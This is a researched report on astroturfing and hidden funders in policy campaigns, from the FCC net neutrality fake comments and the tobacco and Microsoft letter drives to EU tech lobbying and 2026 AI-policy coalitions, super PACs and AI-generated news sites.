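The lobbying firm for Broadband for America's campaign arranged for lead generators to collect the comments. Lead generators gather people's contact details, often by offering them something free, and sell the details to other businesses. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) counted six lead generators in the campaign. The plan was to get nearly 80% of the comments through co-registration, which means placing a request next to a marketing offer. Someone who gave their details to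 claim a discounted children's film or a free trial of a "male enhancement" product would also see an invitation to join the campaign against net neutrality. The remaining comments would come from advertisements on other websites.

Even if the lead generators had followed this plan honestly, the results would have been weak evidence of public opinion. A person who ticks a box while claiming a free gift may not have thought about internet regulation at all. The FCC would also have seen only the finished comment, not the offer that attracted the signer.

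Investigators found that the lead generators had fabricated people's responses to meet their targets. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”* traced the fabrication at one small Californian advertising company. Broadband for America hired a political consultancy, which hired another company, which hired the advertising firm. The firm claimed that its advertisements had persuaded more than 1.5 million people to take part, but none of them had agreed. It had copied about 1.4 million names and addresses from hacked records posted online in 2016. It took most of the others, about 100,000, from a list it had supplied a year earlier for a different FCC proceeding.

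BuzzFeed News identified the firm as LCX Digital in a 2019 investigation. The Attorney General's office named LCX in 2023, when it announced a second round of settlements. According to The Independent, LCX and another company, Lead ID, each fabricated responses for 1.5 million people.

Some of the people the lead generators impersonated were dead. The FCC received a comment in favor of dropping net neutrality under the name of Kenneth Langsam of Nassau County, New York, seven years after he died. Members of Congress also received half a million fake letters.

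The $4.2 million works out at about 50 cents for each fake comment. The funders could not have known from that price alone that something was wrong, because collecting names through a web form is also cheap. But they had little assurance that the comments were genuine. Each lead generator had a target to meet, and copying a stolen list was easier than persuading a million strangers. In LCX's case, two companies stood between it and the group paying for the names.

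### Who paid the penalties

Three lead generators settled with the Attorney General's office in 2021, Fluent for $3.7 million, Opt-Intelligence for $550,000 and React2Media for $150,000. They were responsible for more than 5.3 million fake comments, according to Route Fifty's *3 Companies Settle Over Millions of Fake Comments* (2021). Insurance Journal (2023) reported that LCX, Lead ID and Ifficient agreed to pay another $615,000 in total. The two rounds of settlements came to about $5 million, more than Broadband for America had spent on the campaign.

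None of the six was a broadband company. The Attorney General's office found no evidence that the broadband companies or their lobbying firm had "direct knowledge" of the fraud, so it did not find that they had broken New York law, but it said their conduct raised serious concerns. Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* quoted the office's conclusion that the organisers had ignored "several significant red flags" about whether the comments were authentic.

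This finding only partly clears the broadband companies. Investigators found that the organisers had hidden the industry's role in the campaign, independently of anything the lead generators did. The companies paid for a campaign that would look spontaneous, and their contractors fabricated its supporters. The long chain of contractors kept the companies legally clear of the fabrication, and also left the organisers with little direct knowledge of what they were buying.

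Besides net neutrality, Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media had worked on more than 100 other campaigns. They had helped produce more than 1 million comments for the FCC, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, and more than 3.5 million digital signatures on letters and petitions. Not all of these were necessarily fake, but investigators found that Fluent and React2Media had committed the same kind of fraud in other campaigns. James's office recommended reforms to prevent a repeat, including stricter checks on signers' consent.

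The student produced 7.7 million fake comments against repeal, almost as many as the industry's contractors produced for it, which shows that this kind of fraud does not need a corporate budget. With the 1.6 million from the unidentified source, fake comments against repeal totalled about 9.3 million, more than the fake ones in favour. A simple count would have shown a majority for net neutrality, most of it fake. Both frauds distorted the count, but the industry's campaign did more harm to individuals because it attributed comments to millions of real people who had not made them.

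### Smokers as a political group

Tobacco companies were hiding their part in grassroots campaigns long before public comments moved online. They had known from their own polls since the 1970s that support for smoking restrictions was growing, and by the 1990s a link to the industry had become a political liability. Officials also gave little weight to groups with an obvious financial interest. A movement of ordinary smokers could make the same arguments with fewer of these disadvantages.

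The public relations firm Burson-Marsteller ran a paid grassroots campaign, the National Smokers Alliance, with money from the cigarette maker Philip Morris, according to SourceWatch's *Burson-Marsteller and the National Smokers Alliance*. SourceWatch, a wiki critical of corporate lobbying, called it more ambitious and better funded than any previous grassroots campaign. *Consent and counter-mobilization* (2007), a journal article, describes the alliance as a front group that operated nationally from 1994 to 1999. The alliance argued that adults should be free to use tobacco without strict regulation or higher taxes.

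Unlike the people in the FCC's files, the many smokers who opposed cigarette taxes and restrictions were real, and they had good reason to organise. But the Chilton survey had found that many others accepted restrictions, so the alliance did not speak for smokers as a whole. Legislators who took it for an independent movement would have missed both that division and Philip Morris's reason for paying.

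Even an alliance of smokers could look self-interested. In 1994 another cigarette maker, R. J. Reynolds, created a front group whose stated goals were not openly about tobacco.

### Letters for Microsoft

In 2001 Microsoft was waiting for a court to decide its punishment for illegally maintaining its monopoly on computer operating systems. The attorneys general of the 18 states that had sued the company alongside the US Justice Department began to receive letters from citizens asking for leniency. The Los Angeles Times' *Lobbyists Tied to Microsoft Wrote Citizens’ Letters* (2001) reported that a group called Americans for Technology Leadership had produced many of them. Microsoft provided some of the group's money, though the group would not say how much. Microsoft had also hired two political consultancies, one with Democratic connections and one with Republican, to help with its grassroots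 campaign.

The group's callers began by telling residents that they were conducting a poll about the case. People who supported Microsoft then received letters to sign, with stamped envelopes already addressed to their state attorney general, the president and their members of Congress. The group varied the wording, typeface, colour and stationery so that the letters would not look alike. Jim Prendergast, its executive director, first told the newspaper that the group had only suggested a few points for people to use in their own letters. When reporters asked why some phrases were identical, he admitted that the group had written them.

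The calls resembled a push poll because the callers disguised their purpose as research. Some residents even believed that the state was asking for their views. But the main aim was to find supporters. Nancy Brown of Minnesota told her caller that she rejected the suggestion that the government had no business interfering with Microsoft. People who disagreed, as she did, had no letter to sign, so the way the callers found supporters determined what the attorneys general saw.

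A consultant told the newspaper that firms typically charged $25 to $75 for each letter from an ordinary citizen, so 100 letters in each of the 18 states would have cost between $45,000 and $135,000. Buyers valued individual letters because officials pay less attention to printed ones. Varying the letters did not work, though. Officials in Iowa noticed that four contained the same sentence about competition and innovation, even though no two letters were identical.

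The best-known detail of the case is that two of the letters in Utah bore the names of dead people. According to the newspaper's account, relatives had crossed out those names and signed for themselves, so the signatures were not forged. The two letters belonged to an earlier batch from Citizens Against Government Waste, another group that Microsoft supported, which had used an outdated mailing list to send people identical letters with their names already typed in. Most of the campaign therefore hid who sponsored and wrote the letters but did not invent supporters, although one letter gave its address as "Tuscon, Utah", a city that does not exist.

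On the day the newspaper published its article, Americans for Technology Leadership announced the results of a poll it had commissioned. In its press release, archived on the Politech mailing list (2001), the group claimed that an overwhelming number of California voters wanted their state to seek a settlement. The group was offering officials both poll results and letters, and it had chosen the poll question and the people who signed the letters.

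Microsoft replied, with some justification, that competitors including AOL, Oracle and Sun Microsystems had for years paid for a political campaign against it. A month later, Hopper (2001) reported for the Associated Press that a lobbyist for Microsoft's competitors had drafted a letter in which six state attorneys general criticised the company's new operating system, Windows XP. Both sides preferred to present their arguments under other people's names, although the attorneys general had staff to check what they were signing and the people who received Microsoft's letters did not.

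State officials said the letters would not sway them. Mike Hatch, Minnesota's attorney general, received about 300 of the identical letters and wrote back to the senders to explain his position. Some apologised, and one wrote, "I sure was misled."

### Small-business groups in Brussels

In 2022, the European Union passed the Digital Services Act, which sets rules for how platforms moderate what their users post, and the Digital Markets Act, which limits how the largest platforms can treat competitors and business customers. That October, after both laws had passed, Paul Tang, René Repasi and Christel Schaldemose, three social-democratic members of the European Parliament, filed complaints about the lobbying over them. They named Google, Amazon and Meta, two trade associations, and three groups that said they represented small businesses or startups. Techzine's *EU lawmakers accuse US big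 tech of shadow lobbying* reported that the three members wanted the EU institutions to bar all eight from meetings if the complaints proved justified.

The three legislators complained that the small-business groups had taken money and instructions from large technology companies while claiming to speak for small ones. They did not allege that anyone had invented supporters. All eight were subject to the rules of the EU's Transparency Register, a public database of lobbyists. Registrants must follow a code of conduct and give accurate information about whom they represent.

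The groups denied wrongdoing, and some of their answers were reasonable. Lomas (2022) collected them in the TechCrunch article *Big Tech and industry lobby groups accused in EU transparency complaints*. Allied for Startups said that more than 40 independent startup associations voted on its policy priorities every year. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which the complaints linked to an unregistered campaign called Targeting Startups, said it had only signed a few joint statements. Google said its own entry on the register declared its partnership with another group, the Connected Commerce Council.

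A legislator who received the council's letter and looked up its entry would have found no link to Google, because the entry listed no members. The link appeared only in Google's entry, which she would have checked only if she already suspected a connection. Amazon said it worked with the council in the United States but not in Europe.

Independent researchers have confirmed much of the funding. *Platform lobbying* (Gorwa, Lechowski and Schneiß, 2024) examined how companies tried to influence the Digital Services Act, using official documents, the register and the work of campaign groups. It found that Allied for Startups had a board of corporate funders made up of Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Meta and Google. In 2020 the group issued ten press releases on the EU's digital proposals and commissioned research on their likely effects. SME Connect, another of the three groups, received money from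 Amazon, Alibaba, Meta, Google and Uber.

Funding does not prove that a group's members disagreed with its positions. Many small firms rely on targeted advertising and online marketplaces, and could have opposed restrictions on them without prompting. Companies other than the largest platforms also organised coalitions. Spotify, which wanted stricter rules for app stores, launched one with publishers and smaller technology firms. Gorwa and colleagues also warned that campaign groups tend to study the cases in which companies seem to have got their way.

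Most surprisingly, Gorwa and colleagues found no sign that Meta, Google, Amazon and the others had asked European users to protest, although they could have reached hundreds of millions of them through their own apps. One explanation they considered is that the companies expected these users to disagree with them. If so, small businesses were useful partly because they were more likely than the public to agree with the platforms.

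The Connected Commerce Council said that the register's staff had already examined its entry and closed the case in June 2022, satisfied that it was accurate. This is limited evidence of accuracy, because the European Ombudsman has criticised the staff for accepting two other organisations' explanations without a meaningful investigation. The staff had not considered those organisations affiliated, although the same person had founded and managed both. The criticism appears in the Ombudsman's 2024 ruling on a dispute over food labelling, *Decision on how the Secretariat of the EU Transparency Register handled complaints*.

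Campaign groups have kept filing complaints, and some have led to changes. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Lobby watchdogs file complaint against Apple front group* (2023) accused ACT, which says it represents app developers, of misleading lawmakers, because more than half of its funding came from Apple. Amazon raised its declared annual spending on EU lobbying from €2.75 million to €5 million after a complaint, according to Kroet's *Amazon's EU lobbying spend hits €5M* (2024). Amazon told The Brussels Times, in *Amazon’s EU lobbying called into question again*, that the new figures came from a routine yearly update. LobbyControl (2025), a German campaign group and one of the complainants, reported that the register had also made Allied for Startups correct its entry after the group had understated its lobbying budget for years.

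## Hidden sponsors and simulated supporters in AI policy

Officials often cannot tell from the names of groups that campaign on AI in the United States who pays for them, as with the small-business groups in Brussels. Campaign Legal Center, in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), counted more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors had given ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. The money went to super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates, and to non-profit groups that need not name their donors. The total includes money from the president of OpenAI and from Anthropic, a rival company that has backed some state AI laws. Most of the large donors are publicly known, and the disputes are mainly about the coalitions and contractors that such money pays for.

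### A child-safety coalition in California

Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that used polling to oppose the ban on state AI laws, co-sponsored a 2025 California bill to protect young chatbot users. Lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology companies opposed the bill, and Governor Newsom vetoed it that October, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. OpenAI and Common Sense Media then promoted rival ballot measures.

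On 9 January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act and announced it together. Common Sense Media (2026) said it had written the measure, which would require chatbot companies to estimate users' ages, stop advertising to children and submit to independent audits. OpenAI pledged $10 million to promote it. Up to this point, both partners had been open about the alliance.

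The day before the announcement, three OpenAI lawyers had formed a political committee, which became the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition. The San Francisco Standard, a local news outlet, later investigated how the coalition recruited its members. According to a blog post by Mysterium VPN, a privacy software company, that retold the findings, emails sent to child-safety groups in February described the initiative as "sponsored by Common Sense", and OpenAI's name appeared only in the fine print of a flyer. When the coalition launched publicly on 17 March, its homepage and member list did not mention OpenAI.

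In February, according to Wikiwand's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*, Common Sense Media met groups that opposed the measure, and the sponsors then put it on hold to negotiate with the legislature. In March the coalition wrote to some of the same groups again, this time asking them to endorse a list of policy priorities that the Standard called "vague but fairly uncontroversial".

The Standard reported that OpenAI was the coalition's only funder. Some supporting groups said they had not known this, and at least two of the 14 listed members resigned. An anonymous non-profit leader told the newspaper that the emails were "pretty misleading" but stopped short of calling them lies. OpenAI had not replied to questions by the time Gizmodo published *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*.

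"Sponsored by Common Sense" was accurate but incomplete, since Common Sense Media had written the measure. But a coalition that speaks in its own name and leaves its only funder off its website fits the definition of a front group. OpenAI can fairly point out that its support for the measure was public. On the day of the coalition's debut, EPIC (2026), a privacy group, announced that it had joined other organisations in a letter asking OpenAI to withdraw the measure, so specialists knew who was behind it. The people who didn't know worked for organisations that do not follow AI policy closely. Their endorsement would probably influence legislators most because they have no obvious stake in the outcome.

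The two groups had been willing to endorse the priorities but resigned because of the funder. Gizmodo suggested that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, might profit from age checks because he also heads a company that sells them. OpenAI had a more direct interest in the terms of the measure, which EPIC argued would limit families' ability to sue. At least seven families had already sued OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations that they linked to ChatGPT. An organisation might support the same protections for children but refuse to help a defendant in those cases.

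### Leading the Future and its contractors

Leading the Future is a super PAC that supports candidates who favour light regulation of AI. It started in August 2025 with a planned $100 million and backing from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Fortune (2025). Brockman and his wife Anna have given $25 million, and the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, have each given that amount. Two political consultants, Zac Moffat and Josh Vlasto, run the PAC.

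The super PAC Leading the Future has a non-profit affiliate, Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors. In 2025 the two groups ran a $10 million campaign for federal preemption, the policy TechNet was polling on at the time. Leading the Future says it supports federal rules and opposes only rules that would hold back innovation.

The super PAC's main donors were known from the start. Reporters and the Midas Project, a watchdog that investigates AI companies, spent much of 2026 tracing what the super PAC's contractors did. They found offers of money to influencers, a news site with invented reporters, and anonymous accounts on X. The evidence linking these to the super PAC varies widely in strength.

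The influencer offers are the best documented. Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers online influencers, received one herself and described the campaign in Wired in May. According to Obsolete, a newsletter by the journalist Garrison Lovely, marketing agencies were offering $5,000 for a TikTok video that presented Chinese AI as a threat to Americans. An employee of SM4, the agency that ran the campaign for Build American AI, said the aim was to shift public debate subtly. The agency also said it reported directly to Vlasto. Because the agency itself named its client to a journalist, there is little doubt about who was paying.

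The news site *The Wire by Acutus* came to light in April, when a reporter called Michael Chen emailed Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, an AI policy advocacy group. Chen wanted comments on a Tennessee AI bill but would take them only in writing, and his questions were loaded. Calvin passed the email to Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project. Johnston found no trace of a Michael Chen at the site.

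*The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, which Johnston wrote for the Midas Project's publication, Model Republic, reports that Acutus had published 94 articles in less than four months. The site called them "independent reporting" but listed no bylines or editors. An AI detector judged 69% of the articles to be entirely machine-written and another 28% partly so. Detectors make mistakes, but the site's public code was much stronger evidence. It contained a form for entering background for the AI to use and questions for an "AI interviewer" to ask, and a button to generate the story. Acutus published 42 of the 94 articles even though an automated reviewer had marked them as needing revision.

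Johnston's work leaves little doubt that a machine wrote the articles, but the connection to Leading the Future is less direct. According to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026), Johnston tied Acutus most closely to Novus Public Affairs, a public relations agency that lists the consulting firm Targeted Victory as a client, and Targeted Victory has connections with Leading the Future. Each link shows only that two organisations do business with each other. Acutus also covered pharmacy reform, franchising and cryptocurrency, so it probably served several of the agency's clients.

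Leading the Future's reply strengthened the case against the super PAC. It said that it had never heard of Acutus, that an outside vendor seemed to have used the site without its knowledge, and that it had ended the vendor's contract. This confirms that a firm the super PAC was paying used Acutus, but not that anyone at the super PAC ordered an article. Johnston went somewhat beyond what he could prove with his headline that "OpenAI's super PAC appears to be funding it".

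Lorenz and Johnston then investigated two anonymous X accounts that seemed to be on opposite sides. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who worry about AI, while "John Doomer" posed as one of them and posted menacing messages. Two weeks before an attack on Altman's property, one message paired a picture of an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911". Others boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies to clog their data centres' cooling systems. People associated with the super PAC had blamed this kind of language for the attack.

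In June, Build American AI admitted that one of its outside vendors had run multiple anonymous accounts that Lorenz and Johnston had exposed. The vendor's instructions have not been made public, and it is still unknown who chose the content. In *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges*, the Tech Oversight Project treated the posts as an attempt to make critics look violent. The vendor may have intended that, or it may have thought it was writing parody.

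The Tech Oversight Project also wrote that almost no one shared the accounts' posts except Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI executive, and affiliates of the super PAC, including Vlasto. If so, the accounts had few real followers. Kwon could have shared a post without knowing who wrote it.

Johnston has also reported activity that no one has traced to a payer. In January more than a dozen conservative influencers posted suspiciously similar attacks on the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to keep advanced AI chips from reaching China. Johnston (2026), in *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, took this as a sign of coordination. It may well be, but similar wording doesn't show who supplied it or whether anyone was paid. He later found pornographic bot accounts promoting posts from groups in the super PAC's network. Anyone can buy such promotion, including an opponent trying to embarrass the groups,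 so it is poor evidence against them.

### OpenAI's statement of 1 June

OpenAI employees were unhappy about the super PAC Leading the Future. At a tense meeting in May, they pressed Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, to clarify OpenAI's relationship with the group. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, used internal Slack messages to describe the pressure on Brockman.

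On 1 June, OpenAI published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). The company said that it had given nothing to super PACs or candidates, and that the Brockmans had supported the super PAC Leading the Future in a personal capacity. It said that it neither directed the super PAC nor had "visibility into their operations", and that no outside political group spoke for it. It also asked groups that campaign on AI to be honest about whom they represent and to avoid astroturfing.

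*OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, disputed parts of this. About a month before the statement, Nathan Leamer, the executive director of Build American AI, had texted Transformer that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". Asked later who did what, he answered that "the corporate funders all have a say" but dealt directly with Moffat and Vlasto, who ran the super PAC that funded his group.

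A spokesman for Leading the Future denied that the super PAC or any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI, and said that Moffat and Vlasto alone made the decisions. OpenAI said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to or been involved with Build American AI.

Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for its president. Brockman's money went to the super PAC Leading the Future, which funds Build American AI, so he could have helped pay for Leamer's work without donating to Leamer's group. If so, the denials are literally true, and Leamer could still be right about who has influence. Only part of this can be checked in public records. Super PACs have to report their donors to the Federal Election Commission, so a gift from OpenAI to Leading the Future should appear there, but a gift to Build American AI would not have to appear in any public record.

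Lehane's role is better established, but OpenAI's 1 June statement left it out. He took part in the early conversations that led to the super PAC. OpenAI confirmed to Transformer that he "was consulted when the PAC was getting stood up", adding that he has no current involvement. People in AI policy circles believe that he picked Vlasto to help lead it, which neither organisation denied when Transformer asked. His early involvement does not prove that OpenAI still has ties to the group.

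The claim that Brockman acted only for himself has some support, since OpenAI employees do give to opposing causes. One of its safety researchers has given at least $428,000 to two super PACs and three candidates, and said one of the super PACs appealed to him because it was pushing back against Brockman. Nobody takes his donations as OpenAI policy, but Brockman is a co-founder and the company's president, and he told Wired that his political donations served OpenAI's mission. According to Obsolete, the Washington policy strategist Dave Kasten wrote that congressional offices routinely say what "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants. If he is right, many officials already disregard the distinction between Brockman's donations and OpenAI's policy, and the statement was partly an attempt to restore it. One OpenAI employee welcomed the post because staff could now show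 it to congressional aides.

Transformer also noticed that the super PAC's positions had moved in the same direction as OpenAI's. After OpenAI endorsed an Illinois AI safety bill, SB 315, Build American AI endorsed it too. Leading the Future later endorsed New York's RAISE Act, although it had spent millions opposing that law's sponsor, Alex Bores. Another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz opposed both measures. This fits the theory that OpenAI influences the super PAC, but Build American AI endorsed the Illinois bill only after it had passed, when the endorsement could no longer help it pass.

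The statement's passage on astroturfing is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own record. The Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition had launched less than three months earlier without OpenAI's name on its homepage, and the statement did not mention the coalition.

### The case against the safety groups

Opponents of stricter AI rules make a similar accusation in reverse, that a few rich donors and one company, Anthropic, created the movement for regulation. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, has repeatedly accused Anthropic of "sophisticated regulatory capture", according to Fortune (2026). Regulatory capture means bending an industry's rules to a company's own advantage, and Sacks says Anthropic does it by frightening people about AI. Wilcox (2026) repeated the charge in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*, published by the conservative outlet Blaze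 Media the week after Anthropic went public.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the rules, since a large developer can absorb compliance costs that would hurt a smaller one. But it has not consistently pushed for the strictest version. In 2024 it asked California's legislators to weaken SB 1047, and they did. Staff at the company also seem to believe its warnings. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that people building AI sincerely thought it could kill everyone by the end of the decade and that this was not a marketing stunt. Anthropic could still have a commercial motive, because a company can believe in a danger and also profit from rules against it. But neither Sacks nor Wilcox is describing astroturfing when Anthropic argues for regulation under its own name.

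Anthropic's political spending more closely resembles Brockman's. In February 2026 the company announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a non-profit that two former members of Congress, a Republican and a Democrat, set up to support candidates who favour AI safeguards. But Public First Action has the same legal form as Build American AI and need not name its other donors, so a voter who sees one of its advertisements will find it similarly hard to work out who paid for it. Campaign Legal Center therefore counts Anthropic's spending alongside that of OpenAI's executives.

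Philanthropists also pay for much of the research and advocacy on AI safety. The largest source is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which distributes money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible and considers AI one of the gravest risks. Coefficient Giving publishes many of its grants, so critics can trace much of this funding.

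When advocacy groups share funders, a handful of donors can look like a broad movement. A legislator who hears from five safety organisations may be hearing one foundation's priorities five times, even though each organisation is sincere. Johnston, who sympathises with the safety groups, concedes in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026) that many of them are well funded and deserve scepticism.

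The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* makes the most specific accusation of astroturfing. The Dossier, a partisan conservative publication, says that organisations in the effective altruism movement built Humans First, a populist campaign about AI aimed at conservatives, to hide that the agenda was theirs. Its evidence is that almost everyone pictured on the group's Instagram account before a rebranding worked for such organisations. If those employees posed as ordinary citizens, the campaign deserves the same criticism as the industry's campaigns. But the photographs don't show who paid for it, and new campaigns often begin with their founders' friends and colleagues.

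AIPI publishes its polls under its own name and is open about its aims, but US law does not require non-profit groups to name their donors publicly. An official who reads an AIPI poll may therefore not know whose money paid for it.

After Coxon resigned, posts calling safety advocates cultists, leftists or paid propagandists multiplied on X. Johnston collected more than 10,000 posts and concluded that accounts with ties to the industry, its political groups and the White House had produced and spread much of the criticism. He also found active critics with no known connection to the industry, including some on the left who dismiss safety fears as hype.

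The analysis is useful for identifying who took part, but it is weaker evidence of a coordinated campaign. Johnston searched for accounts that were already attacking safety groups, and people with the same politics often repeat one another without being paid to. The same search of posts praising Coxon would presumably have found many employees of safety organisations.

Fake accounts have also appeared among critics of the industry's data centres, though their sponsor seems to be foreign. In June 2026 OpenAI said that ChatGPT accounts linked to China had written posts blaming data centres for higher electricity bills (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback*, 2026). In August X reported about 200 suspected Chinese accounts posting on AI and energy, out of 200,000 it had identified in a wider investigation. Axios' headline, *China is secretly fueling America's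 data center rage* (2026), is much stronger than those numbers support.

In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta cautions that China exploited opposition that already existed. DiResta studied such operations at the Stanford Internet Observatory, and recalls that social media companies often used to give outside researchers data on the accounts they removed so that others could check the findings. Independent evidence shows more opposition than two hundred accounts could have created. A Gallup poll found that 70% of Americans oppose building an AI data centre in their area, and in June 86% of voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent ban on data centres. The industry also has a reason to stress the Chinese connection, since the influencer campaign for Build American AI was meant to frame China as the danger.

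### Who disclosed what, and when

| Group | Known funder | What the public could learn at the time | What came out later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition | OpenAI | OpenAI backed the ballot measure | OpenAI paid for the whole coalition |
| Leading the Future | The Brockmans, Andreessen and Horowitz | Its main backers, from its launch | A vendor had used the Acutus news site |
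| Build American AI | Leading the Future; other donors not public | Its tie to the super PAC | Offers to influencers, and a vendor's anonymous accounts |
| Public First Action | Anthropic; other donors not public | Anthropic's gift | No comparable findings |
| Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm (2024 poll) | Not traced here | The poll's results, without the client's name | The client's identity |

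The AI industry and the supporters of stricter regulation have both disclosed their largest political gifts, and both use non-profit groups that can keep other donors secret. In the case of a 2024 poll on SB 1047, supporters of regulation also kept a client's name off a document meant to persuade legislators. Contractors for the industry's network invented a journalist and posed as an opponent of AI, and no one has documented anything as deceptive by the groups that want stricter rules.

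Part of the difference may arise because the Midas Project, which did much of the investigating, looks into AI companies and not their critics. The critics do have motivated opponents with money and access to the White House, but so far these opponents have mostly attacked the critics' ideology and funding. On the present evidence, officials have more reason to check for invented supporters in the industry's campaigns than in its critics', and about equal reason to ask either side who its donors are.

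Most of these campaigns misled people outside government. Child-safety groups received the emails, TikTok users watched the influencers, and X users saw the fake accounts. Officials would have seen the results later, as a list of endorsements or an impression of public anger, and by then the funder's name was no longer attached.

### The price of a simulated supporter

Generative AI can write a letter from a fake supporter for almost nothing. A real citizen's letter cost at least $25 in 2001, and a fake net neutrality comment cost about 50 cents in 2017. A 150-word letter is roughly 200 tokens, the units in which AI companies bill for text. At $10 per million tokens, it costs a fifth of a cent, so a million different letters would cost about $2,000.

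Language models' ability to vary text matters more than the money they save on writing it. A repeated sentence was enough to expose the letters supporting Microsoft. A language model can write every letter differently, in the voice of a nurse or a retired farmer, which removes that clue.

AI can also keep an outlet running with very little labour. At Acutus, dealing with the problems that the automated reviewer flagged took a median of 44 seconds per article. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, counted 277 AI-generated news sites in June 2023 and more than 3,700 by the summer of 2026, according to Plagiarism Today.

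Fake personas have also become more responsive. *Digital Yard Signs*, a 2024 study, described a network of X accounts with invented names and conservative personas that posted to make support look larger than it was but never answered replies. Two years later, the news site Acutus had a tool for conducting interviews. The site obtained real quotations from people, according to Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists*, and these made its articles look more like journalism.

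Media Confidential's *Fake Avatars Flooding Social Media* (2026) reported that The New York Times identified at least 304 TikTok accounts with AI-generated pro-Trump influencers between January and April 2026. President Trump reposted at least one of these avatars. The accounts promoted a politician, not an AI policy, but a contractor could use the same method to campaign for or against a bill.

Reaching a real audience still costs a lot. Acutus drew almost no readers. If the Tech Oversight Project is right, the people who spread the posts of "John Doomer" and its counterpart were mostly insiders. While a contractor for Build American AI was running fake accounts, an agency working for the same group was offering human influencers $5,000 a video. The group would have had no reason to pay that much if invented people could get the same effect.

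Letters and comments to officials do not depend on public attention. An agency has to consider the comments it receives even if nobody else reads them, so a campaign aimed at the agency needs only names and text. AI can now write the text, and the net neutrality campaign showed how cheaply a contractor can get the names.

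## How polls and campaigns reach officials, and what they change

A commissioned poll changes a rule only if someone with a say in the decision sees it, believes it, and would otherwise have acted differently. Sponsors can fairly easily pay to put a poll in front of officials. Political scientists have studied the other two conditions with surveys of politicians and field experiments, and their results give sponsors less reason for confidence.

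### From the pollster to the official

Political newsletters reach a legislature quickly because aides read them daily and their editors need short, new items. A sponsor can give the editors a poll result before releasing the questionnaire, as the California Chamber of Commerce did with its poll on SB 1047. Editors may add context the sponsor would rather leave out. According to The American Prospect, the newsletter that carried the Chamber's figure also acknowledged that other polls had found very different views. American Edge avoided that risk by paying for sponsored messages, so it could choose every word.

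A trade association also controls what its press releases report, and TechNet left out the lower of its two results on a national AI policy. Lobbying meetings are the hardest route to trace. US law does not require interest groups to report which legislators they lobby, as Serlin and You pointed out, so outsiders usually can't tell who saw a poll or how the lobbyist described it.

Firms can also attach a poll to a written submission. In the US notice-and-comment procedure, an agency has to answer the important points that commenters raise, and a court may later review its answers. But the law seldom requires an agency to consider whether the public likes a proposal, so a figure for public support carries little legal weight. Survey evidence matters more when a rule depends on what people understand, such as whether customers realise they are talking to a chatbot.

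Some companies publish surveys under their own names, as Uber did with its driver surveys. Readers then know who paid, but not whether the company withheld other results.

### What selective release can add

A sponsor can commission several polls and publish only the most favorable one, but the gain is modest. If opinion is evenly split, the most favorable of five identical polls of 1,000 people will overstate support by about 1.8 points on average, and each further poll adds less than the one before.

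| Identical polls commissioned | Average gain from publishing the best | Gain if the true margin of error is ±5.2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 points | 1.5 points |
| 5 | 1.8 points | 3.1 points |
| 20 | 3.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 100 | 4.0 points | 6.7 points |

The last column uses the margin that AIPI reported for its July 2024 poll. Even a sponsor who ran 100 polls and published only the most favorable one would gain less than seven points. The Chamber's question and the one that Colson and Ball wrote together produced results 34 points apart, and testing a second wording costs no more than running a second poll.

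Choosing which questions to publish from a single poll is cheaper still and can raise the reported figure more. In its July poll on SB 1047, AIPI announced a result 12 points higher than the one it left out. A sponsor can also test several wordings privately and publish the most favourable result. The gain then depends on how much the results differ between wordings, and a larger sample does not reduce it.

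### What politicians think voters want

Many politicians do not know what their voters think, which makes a lobbyist's poll more useful to them. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, Broockman and Skovron (2018) used 3,765 surveys of American state legislators and candidates from 2012 and 2014. They asked the politicians what percentage of people in their district would agree with various policies, then compared the answers with estimates from a large academic survey, which had 56,200 respondents in 2014.

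Politicians of both parties thought their districts were more conservative than they were. They underestimated support for same-sex marriage by about seven points and support for background checks on gun buyers by about 36 points. Republicans made the larger errors, overestimating support for the conservative position by more than ten points on every issue. Politicians from more liberal districts gave more liberal estimates, but nearly everyone's estimates were too far to the right.

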